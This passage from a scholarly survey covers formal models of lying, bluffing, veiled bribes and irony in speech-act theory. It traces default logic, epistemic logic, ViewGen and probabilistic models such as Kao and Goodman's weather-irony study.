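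But this game omits a reply that would state the answer outright, here a plain "No". To test for safety, the lawyer has to add that reply and ask why Bronston did not choose it. Evasive speakers avoid saying "No" because it can't mislead anyone about what they have committed themselves to. Suppose that p is 0.3, that an evasive witness never says "No", and that a straightforward one says it 80% of the time. Once Bronston has said something else, the probability that he is evasive rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. Taking his reply as a "no" is now worth about −0.7, so the lawyer should not rely on it.

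An implicature is safe if it remains H's best interpretation in every extended game of this sort. Bronston's implicature fails this test. The result would have been different if he had said "Only my company had an account", because "only" excludes others, and in reply to that question the obvious person to exclude is Bronston. When the speaker and hearer have the same interests, as when a box office clerk offers a customer seats in a different part of the theatre, the hearer can rely on the implicature without this test.

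The test explains well why the lawyer should have pressed the point, but its result depends on the probabilities. In the extended game, a straightforward Bronston gets the same payoff of −1 from saying "No", mentioning the company or refusing to answer, so the payoffs give him no reason to prefer "No". Asher and Lascarides assume that he would still prefer it, because it is the surest way to put an answer on the record.

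### Veiled bribes and threats

Bronston wanted his hearers to believe something false, but other speakers use indirect speech to convey a true message while avoiding the consequences of having said it. In 2008, the psychologist Steven Pinker, with Martin Nowak and James Lee, explained this using the example of a driver stopped for speeding who wants to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest.

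| The driver... | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| does not offer a bribe | ticket | ticket |
| offers a bribe openly | goes free | arrest |
| hints, for example by asking whether they could settle the matter here | goes free | ticket |

Hinting at a bribe is the best choice whether the officer is corrupt or honest. A corrupt officer looks for the hidden offer and accepts it, while an honest one may suspect a bribe but lacks the evidence for an arrest. A hint obvious enough for a court to convict on would be no better than an open offer.

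In this plan, S wants H to recognize the offer if H is corrupt, and would prefer H to miss it otherwise. The 1980 theory can't represent this, because its speakers know what they want H to recognize and it has no conditional actions. Under the theory, the driver has still offered a bribe if the officer takes the hint as intended, because deniability affects what the officer can prove about the driver's intentions, not the intentions themselves.

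A veiled threat is more puzzling, because the hearer often understands it perfectly well. A gangster who tells a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to such a nice shop wants the threat to be understood, and it is. The lack of proof matters if the shopkeeper goes to the police, but people also hint when no court will be involved, as in sexual advances between colleagues. Pinker and his co-authors suggest that plain words, unlike hints, make a message common knowledge. After a clumsy hint and a polite refusal, H may be sure what S meant, but S can still think that H might have missed it, and H can think that S thinks so. The two can go on as colleagues because the series of beliefs needed for mutual belief is incomplete, as in Strawson's umbrella example.

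## How beliefs change after an insincere statement

The liar on the platform succeeds because H concludes that S believes the train is on time. H would not have concluded this if the two of them had just heard the loudspeaker announce a delay. A statement's effect on H's beliefs therefore depends on what H believed beforehand, and Perrault and Allen's operators cannot account for this.

### Why fixed effects fail

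In the 1980 theory, every agent believes that an action happens only if its preconditions hold. Perrault and Allen write this as B(a, ACT(b) → PRE), for any agents a and b and any action ACT with precondition PRE. The precondition of INFORM(S, H, P) is KNOW(S, P), which requires P to be true. So if H believes that S has informed H that the train is on time, H must already believe that the train is on time. This makes DECIDE TO BELIEVE redundant. It also means that an H who suspects a lie can't describe S's act as an INFORM.

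H could fall back on the surface act, S.INFORM, since it has no preconditions, but its effect, B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P))), also causes a problem. KNOW(H, P) means that P is true and H believes it, and in this theory anyone who wants two things together wants each of them. H would therefore have to believe that S wants the train to be on time, though an H who sees through the lie may know that S is glad of the delay.

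Even a weaker effect, for example that H believes S wants H to believe P, fails when S says "The train is on time" to test a microphone. *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts* (Appelt and Konolige, 1988) claims that every effect of this kind has a counterexample, however many beliefs and goals it nests. It adds that theories with such effects need long chains of reasoning to derive even the simplest consequence of an ordinary remark.

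One alternative is to list the conditions under which each effect follows, as Cohen and Levesque do. Appelt and Konolige accept this in principle but find it impractical. Some of the conditions concern what an agent does not believe, so a program would have to store everything that H has no opinion about. They wanted a program to assume that nothing prevents an effect unless it has information to the contrary.

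Perrault's *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse* (1987) treats an utterance as a relation between the mental states of speaker and hearer before it and their mental states afterwards. The speaker's state beforehand determines which illocutionary act the speaker has performed, while perlocutionary acts such as convincing also depend on the states afterwards. Default rules connect the earlier states to the later ones, because a declarative sentence normally conveys a belief that the speaker may not have.

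### Default rules

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) introduced the logic of default rules. A default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. An agent who believes the prerequisite may draw the conclusion if the justifications are consistent with everything else the agent believes. Perrault used only what Reiter called normal defaults, where the justification is the conclusion itself. The notation p ⇒ q means "if p, and nothing contradicts q, conclude q".

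Suppose H sees a departure board that lists the Montreal train as on time. H uses the default that whatever the board shows is normally true, and concludes that the train is on time. If H then sees an empty track at the departure time, the conclusion contradicts a fact, so H has to give it up. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new premise never removes a conclusion.

Now suppose H has seen no track but hears the loudspeaker announce a delay, and also uses the default that announcements are normally true. H can apply either default but not both, since each conclusion rules out the other. This gives two extensions, which are consistent sets of beliefs that an agent can reach by applying defaults until no more apply. In one the train is on time, and in the other it is late. In Reiter's logic, a theory with only normal defaults always has at least one extension, but the logic has no rule for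 choosing between two.

### Perrault's axioms and defaults

Perrault's theory appeared as a technical report in 1987 and as a chapter of *Intentions in Communication* in 1990, under the title *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*. Its part on statements uses only belief, indexed by time. B₀ is belief at the moment of the utterance, and B₁ is belief just after it. Belief follows much the same idealized logic as in Cohen and Perrault's theory, except that agents also know what they don't believe. DO₀(X, UTTER(P)) means that X utters a declarative sentence with the content P.

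| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | B₀(X, P) → B₁(X, B₀(X, P)) | X remembers what X believed |
| Persistence | B₁(X, B₀(X, P)) → B₁(X, P) | X still believes what X remembers believing |
| Observability | DO₀(X, ACT) ∧ DO₀(Y, observe X doing ACT) → B₁(Y, DO₀(X, ACT)) | Y believes that the actions Y observes have happened |
| Belief transfer (default) | B₁(X, B₁(Y, P)) ⇒ B₁(X, P) | X normally believes what X thinks Y believes |
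| Declarative (default) | DO₀(X, UTTER(P)) ⇒ B₀(X, P) | people normally believe what they say |

The first three are axioms and have no exceptions. Belief transfer also applies at time 0, or at any other single moment.

A further schema extends the defaults to agents' beliefs. If p ⇒ q is a default, then so is B(X, p) ⇒ B(X, q), for any agent X and any time. H can therefore use the declarative default to work out what S believes, and S can use it to work out what H will conclude about S. The schema also applies to the defaults it produces, so beliefs can be nested to any depth.

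Asher and Lascarides later used rules close to the two defaults and called them Sincerity and Competence. H needs Sincerity to infer S's belief from S's words, and Competence to infer the facts from S's belief.

### Four speakers say that the train is on time

Let P again be "the train is on time". Suppose S and H stand face to face, so that each observes the utterance and can see that the other does too.

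**A sincere statement.** S believes P, and H has no opinion. H reasons as follows.

1. B₁(H, DO₀(S, UTTER(P))): S said that the train is on time (observability).
2. B₁(H, B₀(S, P)): S believed it when saying it (declarative default, inside H's beliefs).
3. B₁(H, B₁(S, P)): S still believes it (memory and persistence, which H takes to hold for S).
4. B₁(H, P): the train is on time (belief transfer).

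S also still believes P, by memory and persistence. S can repeat H's four steps one level deeper and conclude that H now believes P, which gives B₁(S, B₁(H, P)). H can work this out in turn, and so on, so each of them comes to hold every belief in the series that makes up mutual belief.

When S tells an undetected lie, S believes ¬P but H still comes to believe P, because H's four steps start from the utterance and not from S's real belief. S again concludes that H believes P, and belief transfer would then make S believe P too. But memory and persistence give B₁(S, ¬P), which blocks the default, so S goes on believing that the train is late. This corrects the fault that Cohen and Perrault had noticed in their 1979 operators, which allowed liars to convince themselves.

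**A lie that H sees through.** S believes ¬P, and H knew this before S spoke. At step 2, H would normally conclude that S believed P, but H remembers that S believed ¬P, so the default does not apply and the inference stops. H may even believe ¬P, because belief transfer works on any belief that H attributes to S, including one that S is trying to hide. If H had instead thought that S knew nothing about the train, H would have learned nothing about it. As long as S does not realize that H knows, S's beliefs are the same as in the undetected lie. If S does realize this and wants H to know, the remark may be ironic.

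Suppose S has not looked at the board and has no view about whether the train is on time, but says "The train is on time" to calm a nervous H. H's steps are the same as before, so H believes P, and S concludes that H does. Belief transfer then gives B₁(S, P), unless something contradicts it. S remembers having had no opinion, B₁(S, ¬B₀(S, P)), but this belief is about an earlier time, so it is consistent with believing P now. The default therefore applies, and S comes to believe that the train is on time as a result of S's own statement.

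Under this theory, bluffing is riskier for the speaker than lying. Appelt and Konolige conclude that speakers could convince themselves of any unsupported proposition by asserting it. This happens because belief transfer applies regardless of where a belief came from. S's only reason to think that H believes P is that S said it, so H's belief gives S no evidence for P.

### Other objections to the defaults

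Appelt and Konolige reject two repairs. The first is a rule that ignorance persists, so that if S had no opinion before speaking, S has none afterwards. They reject it because H had no opinion either, and the rule would stop H from learning anything from anyone. The second is to make the defaults easier to defeat, which means giving up normal defaults. They reject it because a theory with other kinds of default may have no extension, and because there was no proof procedure for such theories.

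Their second objection is that the persistence axiom has no exceptions, so an H who believes that the train is late will go on believing it whatever S says. H can conclude that S honestly believes the train is on time, but can't be persuaded of it. Beliefs about S persist in the same way. Suppose H thinks that S has heard no news about the train and so has no opinion about whether it is late. S, who has just spoken to the driver, says that it is on time. H's earlier belief that S had no opinion defeats the declarative default, so H has to regard S as insincere even though S is well informed.

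Herzig, Lang and Longin (2002), in *I thought you didn't know!*, start with a hearer H who believes that a speaker S is sincere and that S does not believe P. If S then informs H that P, H has to revise a belief. They say this is why many logics with acts of informing deal only with true beliefs.

Perrault knew that the persistence axiom was a simplification, and the chapter's abstract calls the theory a "limited solution to the problem of belief revision". But relaxing the axiom brings back the problem of the board and the loudspeaker. If H starts out believing ¬P, the theory then has one extension in which H keeps that belief, another in which H believes S, and perhaps a third in which H suspends judgement. Any of these can correctly describe a real hearer, and default logic gives no reason to prefer one. Csinger (1991), in *Implementing a Normative Theory of Communication in a Framework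 for Default Reasoning*, wrote principles of communication as defaults in a working program and still listed multiple extensions among the unsolved problems.

The third objection is about computation. To show that S believes P, a program that applies belief transfer backwards looks for some H such that S believes that H believes P. This is itself a statement about what S believes, so the rule applies again, and the search may never end. If the program instead works forwards from what it knows, it has to apply the rule to everything S believes about anyone else's beliefs, almost none of which concerns the train.

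The time indices add to the computation. *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* points out that in logics of this type a program must deduce separately, at each level of nesting, that a belief has lasted from one moment to the next.

### Ranking the evidence

Appelt and Konolige rank the sources of information so that a default can't override anything better supported. They use hierarchic autoepistemic logic, which Konolige developed from a logic by Robert Moore. A theory in this logic consists of smaller theories, ordered with the strongest evidence at the bottom. Each one inherits the conclusions of those below it. Its rules can also depend on what those lower theories lack, as in "conclude q unless a lower theory contains not-q". A rule can't depend on what is missing from its own theory or from any theory above it.

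In the station example, H could put observations at level 0, the rule about announcements at level 1 and the rule about the board at level 2. On hearing of a delay, H concludes at level 1 that the train is late, which blocks the rule about the board and leaves one result instead of two extensions. Moore's logic can also produce several results, and in general no procedure can confirm every conclusion that does follow. The ranked version has a workable procedure whenever the reasoning within each level does.

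For speech acts, level 0 holds the most reliable information about what S and H believe, and level 1 holds the defaults about statements. L₀ means "level 0 contains", and W₀ marks what S wanted when speaking. Once S has uttered P, the two main rules are:

- Speaker: ¬L₀ ¬B₁(S, P) → B₁(S, P)
- Hearer: ¬L₀ ¬B₁(H, P) ∧ ¬L₀ B₁(H, ¬B₁(S, P)) ∧ ¬L₀ B₁(H, ¬W₀(S, B₁(H, P))) → B₁(H, P)

Under the speaker rule, S believes P after making the statement unless, according to level 0, S doesn't. Under the hearer rule, H believes P unless, according to level 0, H doesn't, H thinks S doesn't believe P, or H thinks S wasn't trying to make H believe P. The last condition covers the microphone test.

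Belief transfer has gone, so S's beliefs no longer depend on what S thinks H believes. Appelt and Konolige's guiding idea was that saying something should never change the speaker's own attitude to it. The theory gives these results:

| What level 0 contains | S afterwards | H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | believes P | believes P |
| S believes ¬P | believes ¬P | believes P |
| S has no opinion on P | has no opinion | believes P |
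| S believes ¬P, and H believes that S does | believes ¬P | not convinced |
| H believes ¬P | believes P | believes ¬P |

In the first case, the theory also implies that S intended H to believe P, intended H to recognize that intention, and so on. The same two rules apply at higher levels, to what S thinks H believes, what H thinks S thinks, and so on, assuming that everyone reasons the same way. Appelt and Konolige built the theory into GENESYS, a program that plans utterances.

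The case in the last row led to competing extensions. If H holds the earlier belief firmly, it goes into level 0 and H keeps it. If H holds it loosely, it goes above level 1, where S's statement overrides it.

Whoever applies the theory must still choose the level at which to place the belief. Appelt and Konolige say they aim only to supply a framework that can represent many strategies for revising beliefs, not to state which strategy an agent should use. The theory can therefore describe both an H who changes their mind and an H who doesn't, but it can't predict which will occur. If H ends up undecided, an entry recording this must be added at level 0.

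The solution for the bluffer has a similar weakness, because S stays unconvinced only because level 0 contains the information that S has no opinion after speaking. Appelt and Konolige had thought it impractical to record ignorance explicitly in this way in Cohen and Levesque's theory, though here a program needs to do so only in unusual cases. The speaker rule also lacks the hearer rule's condition about S's intentions. If a technician tests a microphone by saying that the moon is made of cheese, the theory implies that the technician believes it, unless level 0 contains information to the contrary.

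Appelt and Konolige dealt only with declarative sentences. To handle imperatives, they would replace the proposition P with the speaker's intention that the hearer bring P about. They would then need a theory of how people adopt and abandon intentions, for which they refer readers to Cohen and Levesque.

Some researchers looked for solutions other than better defaults. *Belief reconstruction in cooperative dialogues* (Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and colleagues, 1998) starts from Perrault's theory but uses ordinary logic, in which conclusions are never withdrawn. It assigns topics to agents, speech acts and formulas to specify which subjects an agent is competent in and which beliefs survive a speech act. McRoy and Hirst, in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, separate the beliefs people have from those they act as if they have. On their approach, a bluffer who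 says the train is on time must act as if it is, but need not believe it.

### Lies as announcements

Later work moved to dynamic epistemic logic, which represents an agent's beliefs by the situations the agent considers possible. The agent believes whatever is true in all of these situations, and an utterance changes which situations the agent considers possible. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses this logic to model truthful, lying and bluffing announcements. The three types differ in what the speaker believes, as do sincere statements, lies and bullshit in the work of Sakama and colleagues.

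The simplest rule for a believed announcement is that everyone stops considering any situation in which it is false. This works when the announcer is an outsider whose beliefs the model leaves out. It fails for S's lie that the train is on time, if the lie is treated as an outsider's false announcement that S believes it. S also hears the announcement, and the only situation S considers possible is one in which the train is late and S knows it. The announcement is false in that situation, so the rule would leave S with no situation to consider possible.

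| | Situations S considers possible | Situations H considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lie | late | late, on time |
| After an outsider falsely announces that S believes the train is on time | none | on time |
| After S's own lie | late | on time |

An agent who considers no situation possible counts as believing everything, so in the second row S believes both the lie and its opposite. Van Ditmarsch therefore needed a separate logic for agents who lie to each other. In that logic, shown in the third row, the lie changes what H considers possible but not S's beliefs about the train. Self-persuasion thus also arose in a logic without belief transfer or defaults, and the solution was again to treat speaker and hearer differently.

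Van Ditmarsch offers three logics for an H who already believes ¬P. A credulous H accepts the statement even if this makes H's beliefs contradictory. A sceptical H accepts it only if it is consistent with what H already believes. A revising H always accepts it and gives up whatever conflicts with it, like the characters in the film *The Invention of Lying*, who believe a claim, then its denial, then the claim again. These alternatives produced the competing extensions, and whoever uses the logic has to choose among them. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) treats resistance as a matter of degree. It measures how far a new proposition diverges from an agent's current beliefs to predict how people's beliefs change while they work together on a task.

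Van Ditmarsch's logic handles statements about belief especially well. In one of his examples, Anne and Bill are each privately told a number, and both know the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number. This tells Bill that she doesn't have 0, since she would then know that he has 1.
2. Bill lies that he knows Anne's number. Anne believes him. If he had 3, he couldn't tell whether she had 2 or 4, so she concludes that he has 1.
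3. Anne says that she knows Bill's number. She is sincere but wrong.
4. Bill sees that she could have made this mistake only if she has 2. He now knows her number, so what he said in step 2 has become true.

A fixed effect of the form "H believes P and S still believes ¬P" could not describe Bill's lie, because the lie starts the exchange that makes P true.

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out S's intentions. This makes the logic simpler, but a plan-based theory needs intentions to distinguish a lie from irony. Guiraud, Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Speech acts as announcements*, include them. They treat asserting P to H as announcing a goal, W(S, B(H, P)). H learns that S wants H to believe P, whether or not H thinks S is honest, and nothing follows about P or about what S believes. So H can suspect S of lying and not accept P, and a bluffing S does not come to believe P.

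But this is again a fixed effect, and the microphone test is still a counterexample. If H already believes that S is not trying to convince anyone, the announcement rules out every situation H considers possible, and H ends up believing everything. Guiraud and colleagues leave belief revision to later work.

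## Irony as insincerity meant to be recognized

Let P again be "the train is on time". A liar and an ironist can both say P while believing ¬P, and they differ only in their intentions. The student who denied cheating to the dean is a third case.

| Speaker | S expects that H... | By saying P, S wants... |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | will think that S believes P | H to believe P |
| Ironist | knows that S believes ¬P | H to see that S was relying on this, and to see why |
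| Student | knows that S believes ¬P | to avoid a confession |

The ironist S expects the hearer H to believe that S believes ¬P, which is written B(S, B(H, B(S, ¬P))). An ordinary liar doesn't expect this, but the student does, so expecting H to see the insincerity is not enough for irony.

The ironist's intention must also be open. Suppose S wants H to notice that S doesn't believe the remark, but to take S for a clumsy liar. H then knows what S believes but still misunderstands the remark, much as the watcher misunderstands the dripping umbrella in Strawson's example.

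### Ruling out lies and mistakes

Yorick Wilks's group at the University of Sheffield turned this contrast into a procedure in their dialogue system ViewGen. The program takes the role of H and builds nested sets of beliefs, such as H's beliefs about what S believes H believes, only when it needs them. It fills them by "ascription", assuming that another agent shares a common belief unless there is evidence to the contrary. Perrault's default rules work similarly.

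ViewGen's INFORM(S, H, P) has two preconditions, B(S, P) and W(S, B(H, P)), and no stated effects. On hearing a statement, H ascribes both preconditions to S unless something blocks them. Accepting P is a separate step, which requires S to be a reliable source and H to have no contrary evidence.

A conflict with what H already believes shows that something unusual is going on. If H believes ¬P, the possibilities are:

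| H also believes | H's conclusion |
|---|---|
| B(S, P) | S is mistaken |
| B(S, ¬P) | S may be trying to deceive H |
| B(S, B(H, B(S, ¬P))) | S is conveying something else, perhaps ironically |
| nothing about S's view of P | H can't tell |

H looks for an implicature only in the third row. There, S knows that H knows that S disbelieves P, so S can't be mistaken about P or hope to deceive H with a lie.

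The group's published argument for this condition contains a slip. A deceiver must think the lie has gone undetected. Detection is B(H, B(S, ¬P)), so the deceiver should hold B(S, ¬B(H, B(S, ¬P))). The group printed this belief without the first negation, as B(S, B(H, B(S, ¬P))), which describes a speaker who thinks H has detected the insincerity. The printed formula would be right for an S who wants to avoid being taken for a deceiver, which may be what they had in mind. The condition in the third row is correct either way.

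In the group's example, the program tells a user, Simon, that it has just deleted a subdirectory. Simon answers "David will be happy." Simon is now S, P is "David will be happy", and D is "H has deleted the subdirectory". H believes that deleting it will make David unhappy, D → ¬P, and believes that S thinks so too. H then reasons as follows:

1. B(H, B(S, D)): S knows about the deletion, because H has just reported it.
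2. B(H, B(S, ¬P)): S therefore expects David to be unhappy. This blocks the precondition B(S, P).
3. B(H, B(S, B(H, D → ¬P))): S assumes that H also knows how David feels about the directory.
4. B(H, B(S, B(H, ¬P))): S therefore expects H to believe that David will be unhappy.
5. H ascribes to S the goal that H should believe this. The goal conflicts with the other precondition, W(S, B(H, P)), and replaces it, so H takes the remark to be ironic and to mean the opposite.

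Wilks's group considered steps 2 and 4 enough to rule out deception, but step 4 is one level of belief short of their own condition. If Simon thinks the program is worried about David and lies to reassure it, steps 1 to 4 all hold. To rule out a lie, H must also believe that S expects H to know what S thinks. ViewGen could derive this belief with one more ascription, since Simon can assume that the program thinks he has the same knowledge of David.

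Step 5 has a different problem. By step 4, S thinks that H already believes David will be unhappy, so a plan to make H believe it would achieve nothing new, and Perrault and Allen's heuristics would count against it. Simon presumably wants the program to see that he disapproves, and neither precondition of INFORM concerns disapproval.

The group conceded that their definition of deception covers only the simplest cases. Real deceivers may set up a deception earlier in a conversation, or steer the conversation away from the subject. This limitation matters less for recognizing irony, because an ironist wants H to notice the insincerity and can be expected to make that possible.

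### Mockery, and irony that does not mean the opposite

Grice's account of irony, like ViewGen's, does not explain the attitude that irony expresses. As Dynel (2017) describes the account in *The Irony of Irony*, the ironist openly breaks the maxim against saying what one believes to be false, and only makes as if to say P. H infers that S means something opposed to P, usually a criticism. Grice linked irony closely to the expression of feelings and attitudes, but the step from P to ¬P does not supply one. Bara and colleagues repeat a further objection from Morgan, that Grice leaves it unclear why H should take P as an ironic ¬P and not as a lie. ViewGen's condition answers that objection.

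Some irony isn't false. After a bad lunch, one diner might ask another "Did you remember to get their business card?", and a question has no truth value to reverse. A good test of the rival theories is a much-repeated example, discussed by Dynel, in which a mother walks into her son's messy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, or at least approves of them. Both preconditions of her INFORM could therefore hold, in which case ViewGen would not search for an implicature.

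On Grice's account, reversing the mother's words gives something like "I hate children who keep their rooms untidy". Dynel objects that the mother's point concerns this child's room, and that a true statement gives H no reason to reverse anything. Dynel keeps Grice's approach but places the insincerity in what the mother implies rather than in what she says. Taken at face value, the remark is irrelevant in a messy room unless it implies praise for the son. The mother makes as if to imply this praise, which is plainly undeserved, and reversing it gives the criticism.

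This repair suits a plan-based theory because it resembles the case of Sally and the cigarette packet. Like Sally, the mother says something true that points to a false conclusion, but she expects her son to see that she rejects that conclusion. H would have to apply ViewGen's checks to what S implies as well as to what S says. The repair still doesn't explain why the mother chose this way of criticizing him.

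**Echo.** Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson hold that an ironist echoes a thought or utterance, attributed to someone else or to an earlier self, and shows a dismissive attitude to it. Giora (1995), in *On Irony and Negation*, quotes their description of that attitude as "ridicule or scorn", and notes that on their view irony has a single meaning and needs no second stage of processing. Since the mother is not dismissing the idea that tidy children are lovable, on this theory she must be echoing a hope that her son is one of them, or the thought that praise would be in order here. That is plausible, and it explains the mockery, which Grice's reversal does not.

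It is hard to tell when an ironist has nothing to echo. In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested a prediction of an early version of the echoic theory, that people perceive irony only where there is earlier material for the ironist to mention. They used a reading comprehension test and concluded that the traditional theory was inadequate. But Giora notes that the echoed opinion can be imaginary, and almost any remark echoes an opinion that somebody might have held. In *Irony and relevance* (1998), Sperber and Wilson still defended the claim that all verbal irony is echoic against proposals to recognize a non-echoic kind.

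Clark and Gerrig proposed a rival to the echo theory in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). The ironist pretends to be a foolish person speaking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real addressee to see through the pretence and so recognize the ironist's attitude. The mother plays a parent who hasn't noticed the mess and is complimenting her son. The theory handles this example more directly than the echo theory does, because a foolish speaker can say something true at the wrong moment. It also translates easily into Perrault and Allen's terms. S performs the surface act S.INFORM and expects H to see that S is not performing the INFORM that would normally go with it. However, a parent who plays shop with a child also pretends openly, without mocking anyone, so pretence alone does not explain the ironist's attitude.

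Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, observes that some people have found the two theories impossible to tell apart and others have combined them. Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines them, and takes the essence of irony to be the range of attitudes it expresses, from mockery to scorn.

**Utsumi's conditions.** Akira Utsumi tried to state what distinguishes irony from everything else. According to Utsumi (1999), in *アイロニーはどのように識別されるか* ("How is irony identified?"), irony presupposes an "ironic environment": S had an expectation, reality does not match it, and S feels negatively about this. The utterance must then display this environment implicitly, by having at least two of three features:

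- It alludes to the expectation.
- It is pragmatically insincere, which in an earlier version covered breaches of politeness or relevance as well as of sincerity.
- It carries indirect cues.

The mother expected a clean room, found a messy one and is annoyed. Her remark alludes to that expectation and is irrelevant as a compliment, so it qualifies as irony even if she says it in a flat voice. The student's denial does not qualify because, though insincere, it does not allude to a disappointed expectation of the student's. Utsumi (2000), in *Verbal irony as implicit display of ironic environment*, added that remarks can be ironic to different degrees, which seems right for a borderline example like the mother's.

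Wilks's group objected that Utsumi gives no way to decide whether an insincerity is intended, deceptive or just a mistake, and that relevance and politeness are too vague to compute with. The objection is fair, but ViewGen provides the missing test, and Utsumi's theory explains why S speaks, which ViewGen does not. H can have beliefs about an expectation, its failure and S's annoyance. A planner could give S the goal that H recognize the annoyance if its language could represent feelings, which the Toronto group's could not.

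### Shared and private disbelief

Airenti, Bara and Colombetti tried to cover indirect requests, irony and deceit with a single theory, cognitive pragmatics. In this theory, two people who communicate act on a plan they at least partly share, called a "behaviour game". H understands an utterance by working out which move it is in which game. "What time is it?" leads H straight to the game of giving information. "I don't have my watch" leads to the same game, but only if H also draws on shared beliefs, for example that a person without a watch can't tell the time.

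In standard communication, whether direct or indirect, H gets from the words to the game by default rules. Irony and deceit block those defaults, for instance the rule that people believe what they say, and so need further inference. Bara and colleagues distinguish the two by who holds the contrary belief. If S and H share the belief ¬P, the utterance is ironic. If only S believes ¬P, it is deceitful. Either kind is simple if S says P outright, and complex if S says some Q that implies P. The railway example gives one of each:

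| | S and H share the belief that the train is late | Only S believes that the train is late |
|---|---|---|
| "The train is on time." | simple irony | simple deceit (a lie) |
| "We'll be in Montreal for lunch." | complex irony | complex deceit |

The same words can therefore be ironic to one hearer and deceitful to another. Bara and colleagues' criterion is simpler than ViewGen's. It excludes the reassuring lie to the program, because a shared belief includes all the nested beliefs. It doesn't exclude the student's remark, because the student and the dean share the belief that there was cheating.

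The theory predicts that children will master simple irony before complex irony, and simple deceit before complex deceit, because holding and combining more mental representations is harder. It doesn't predict whether simple irony is harder than a lie. Bara and colleagues support it with findings from other researchers:

| Age | Finding | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| first year | infants find it funny when someone breaks the usual pattern of giving and taking | Reddy |
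| 2 to 3 | children understand a good deal about what familiar people will find funny | Dunn |
| from 3 | children lie to escape unpleasant consequences | Bussey; Lewis and colleagues |
| 4, but not 3 | children understand that someone is pretending in order to deceive | Peskin |
| 6 and 8 | children can supply ironic endings to stories, and the older ones construct more complex ones | Lucariello and Mindolovich |
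| 7 | children become good liars | Leekam; Peskin |

The evidence for an early stage of simple irony is weak. An infant who laughs when an adult holds back a toy has noticed a broken expectation, but nobody has said P to mean ¬P. Bara and colleagues infer that simple irony can't require thinking about other people's thoughts, since infants can't yet do so. It seems more natural to conclude that the infants' humour is not irony. A study by Dews and colleagues is more relevant. It compared direct ironies with indirect ones, where S says something whose consequence is the opposite of what S means. Adults more often ranked indirect ironies as the funniest, while children more often preferred direct ones. This fits the prediction, although finding a remark funny isn't the same as understanding it.

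The evidence on deceit is better, because some of it comes from experiments that varied a task's difficulty. Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg found that preschool and kindergarten children did better on deception tasks with fewer characters, episodes and scenes. Russell, Jarrold and Potel removed the opponent from a test of complex deception, so that there was nobody to deceive, and the gap between three- and four-year-olds hardly changed. They concluded that three-year-olds fail because of the mental load, not because they can't conceive of planting a false belief. Both results support the idea that complexity makes these acts hard, but they are weaker evidence for behaviour games or blocked defaults, since a theory like ViewGen's would also predict that more nesting makes an act harder.

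### "The weather is terrible" on a sunny day

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, built the attitude into the model from the start. Their hearer works out the probability of each combination of weather, w, and speaker's feelings, a, from the utterance u:

P(w, a | u) ∝ P(w) P(a | w) Σ<sub>q</sub> P(q) P<sub>S</sub>(u | w, a, q)

P(w) is what H expects of the weather from looking at it, and P(a | w) is how people usually feel about such weather. The variable q is the question that S is addressing, which H has to guess. S may be saying what the weather is like, whether S feels good or bad about it ("valence"), or how strongly S feels ("arousal"). P<sub>S</sub> is the probability that S would choose these words. It increases with how well the words would answer q for a listener who took them literally.

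Suppose the sun is shining and S says "The weather is terrible." The remark describes the weather badly, but it would lead a literal listener to conclude that S has strong feelings, which is correct if S is delighted. H can therefore infer that S is conveying strength of feeling, and that the weather is amazing. When Kao and Goodman left strength of feeling (arousal) out of their model, the remark gave a literal listener no true information, and the simulated hearer concluded that the weather was terrible despite the sunshine. The full model's interpretation still depends on the words, since its result for "The weather is ok" in the same sunshine is that the weather is neutral.

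To get realistic probabilities, they showed 49 people nine pictures of weather and asked how a person looking out at each view would rate it and feel about it. Another 59 people saw the same pictures and read what a woman called Ann said to a friend who was looking out of the window with her. They rated how ironic she was being, what she thought of the weather and how she felt. "The weather is terrible" scored 0.90 for irony with a sunny picture and 0.15 with a bad-weather one. The correlations between the models and people's interpretations were:

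| Model | Weather | Good or bad feeling | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal meaning only | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| picture only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| words, picture and valence | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| words, picture, valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| best possible, given the noise in the ratings | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A model that ignores the words already reaches 0.79 in the first column, so the full model's result there is less impressive than it looks. The gain in the second column, from 0.84 to 0.96, is better evidence that the full model captures something about irony. Kao and Goodman fitted three parameters to the same ratings, so the figures show how well the model fits those ratings, not how well it predicts new ones.

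The irony ratings also bear on the echo theory, because people found "terrible" on a sunny day highly ironic even though nobody in the experiment had forecast bad weather. An echo theorist can reply that people imagined a gloomy forecast, but then the prediction about earlier material is much weaker. Kao and Goodman say that their model does not account for what motivates the echo and pretence theories, such as the use of irony to remind people of a broken norm.

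The model also doesn't distinguish irony from lying. Its speaker chooses words for a listener who would believe them, and the model doesn't represent S wanting H to see through the remark. Ann could hardly be lying in the example because she and her friend are looking at the same sky. This shared view rules out a lie, whereas ViewGen uses nested beliefs to do so.

### Irony and language models

Feelings are harder to list for subjects other than the weather. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, therefore replace them with a "rhetorical strategy", such as speaking literally, ironically or in hyperbole. H works out what the words would mean under each strategy and weights the results by how likely S is to be using it. On Kao and Goodman's weather data, the average error was slightly smaller than with feelings, 0.123 against 0.128. But the weights came from people's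 irony ratings, so the model did not have to solve the hardest part of the problem, recognizing that S is being ironic.

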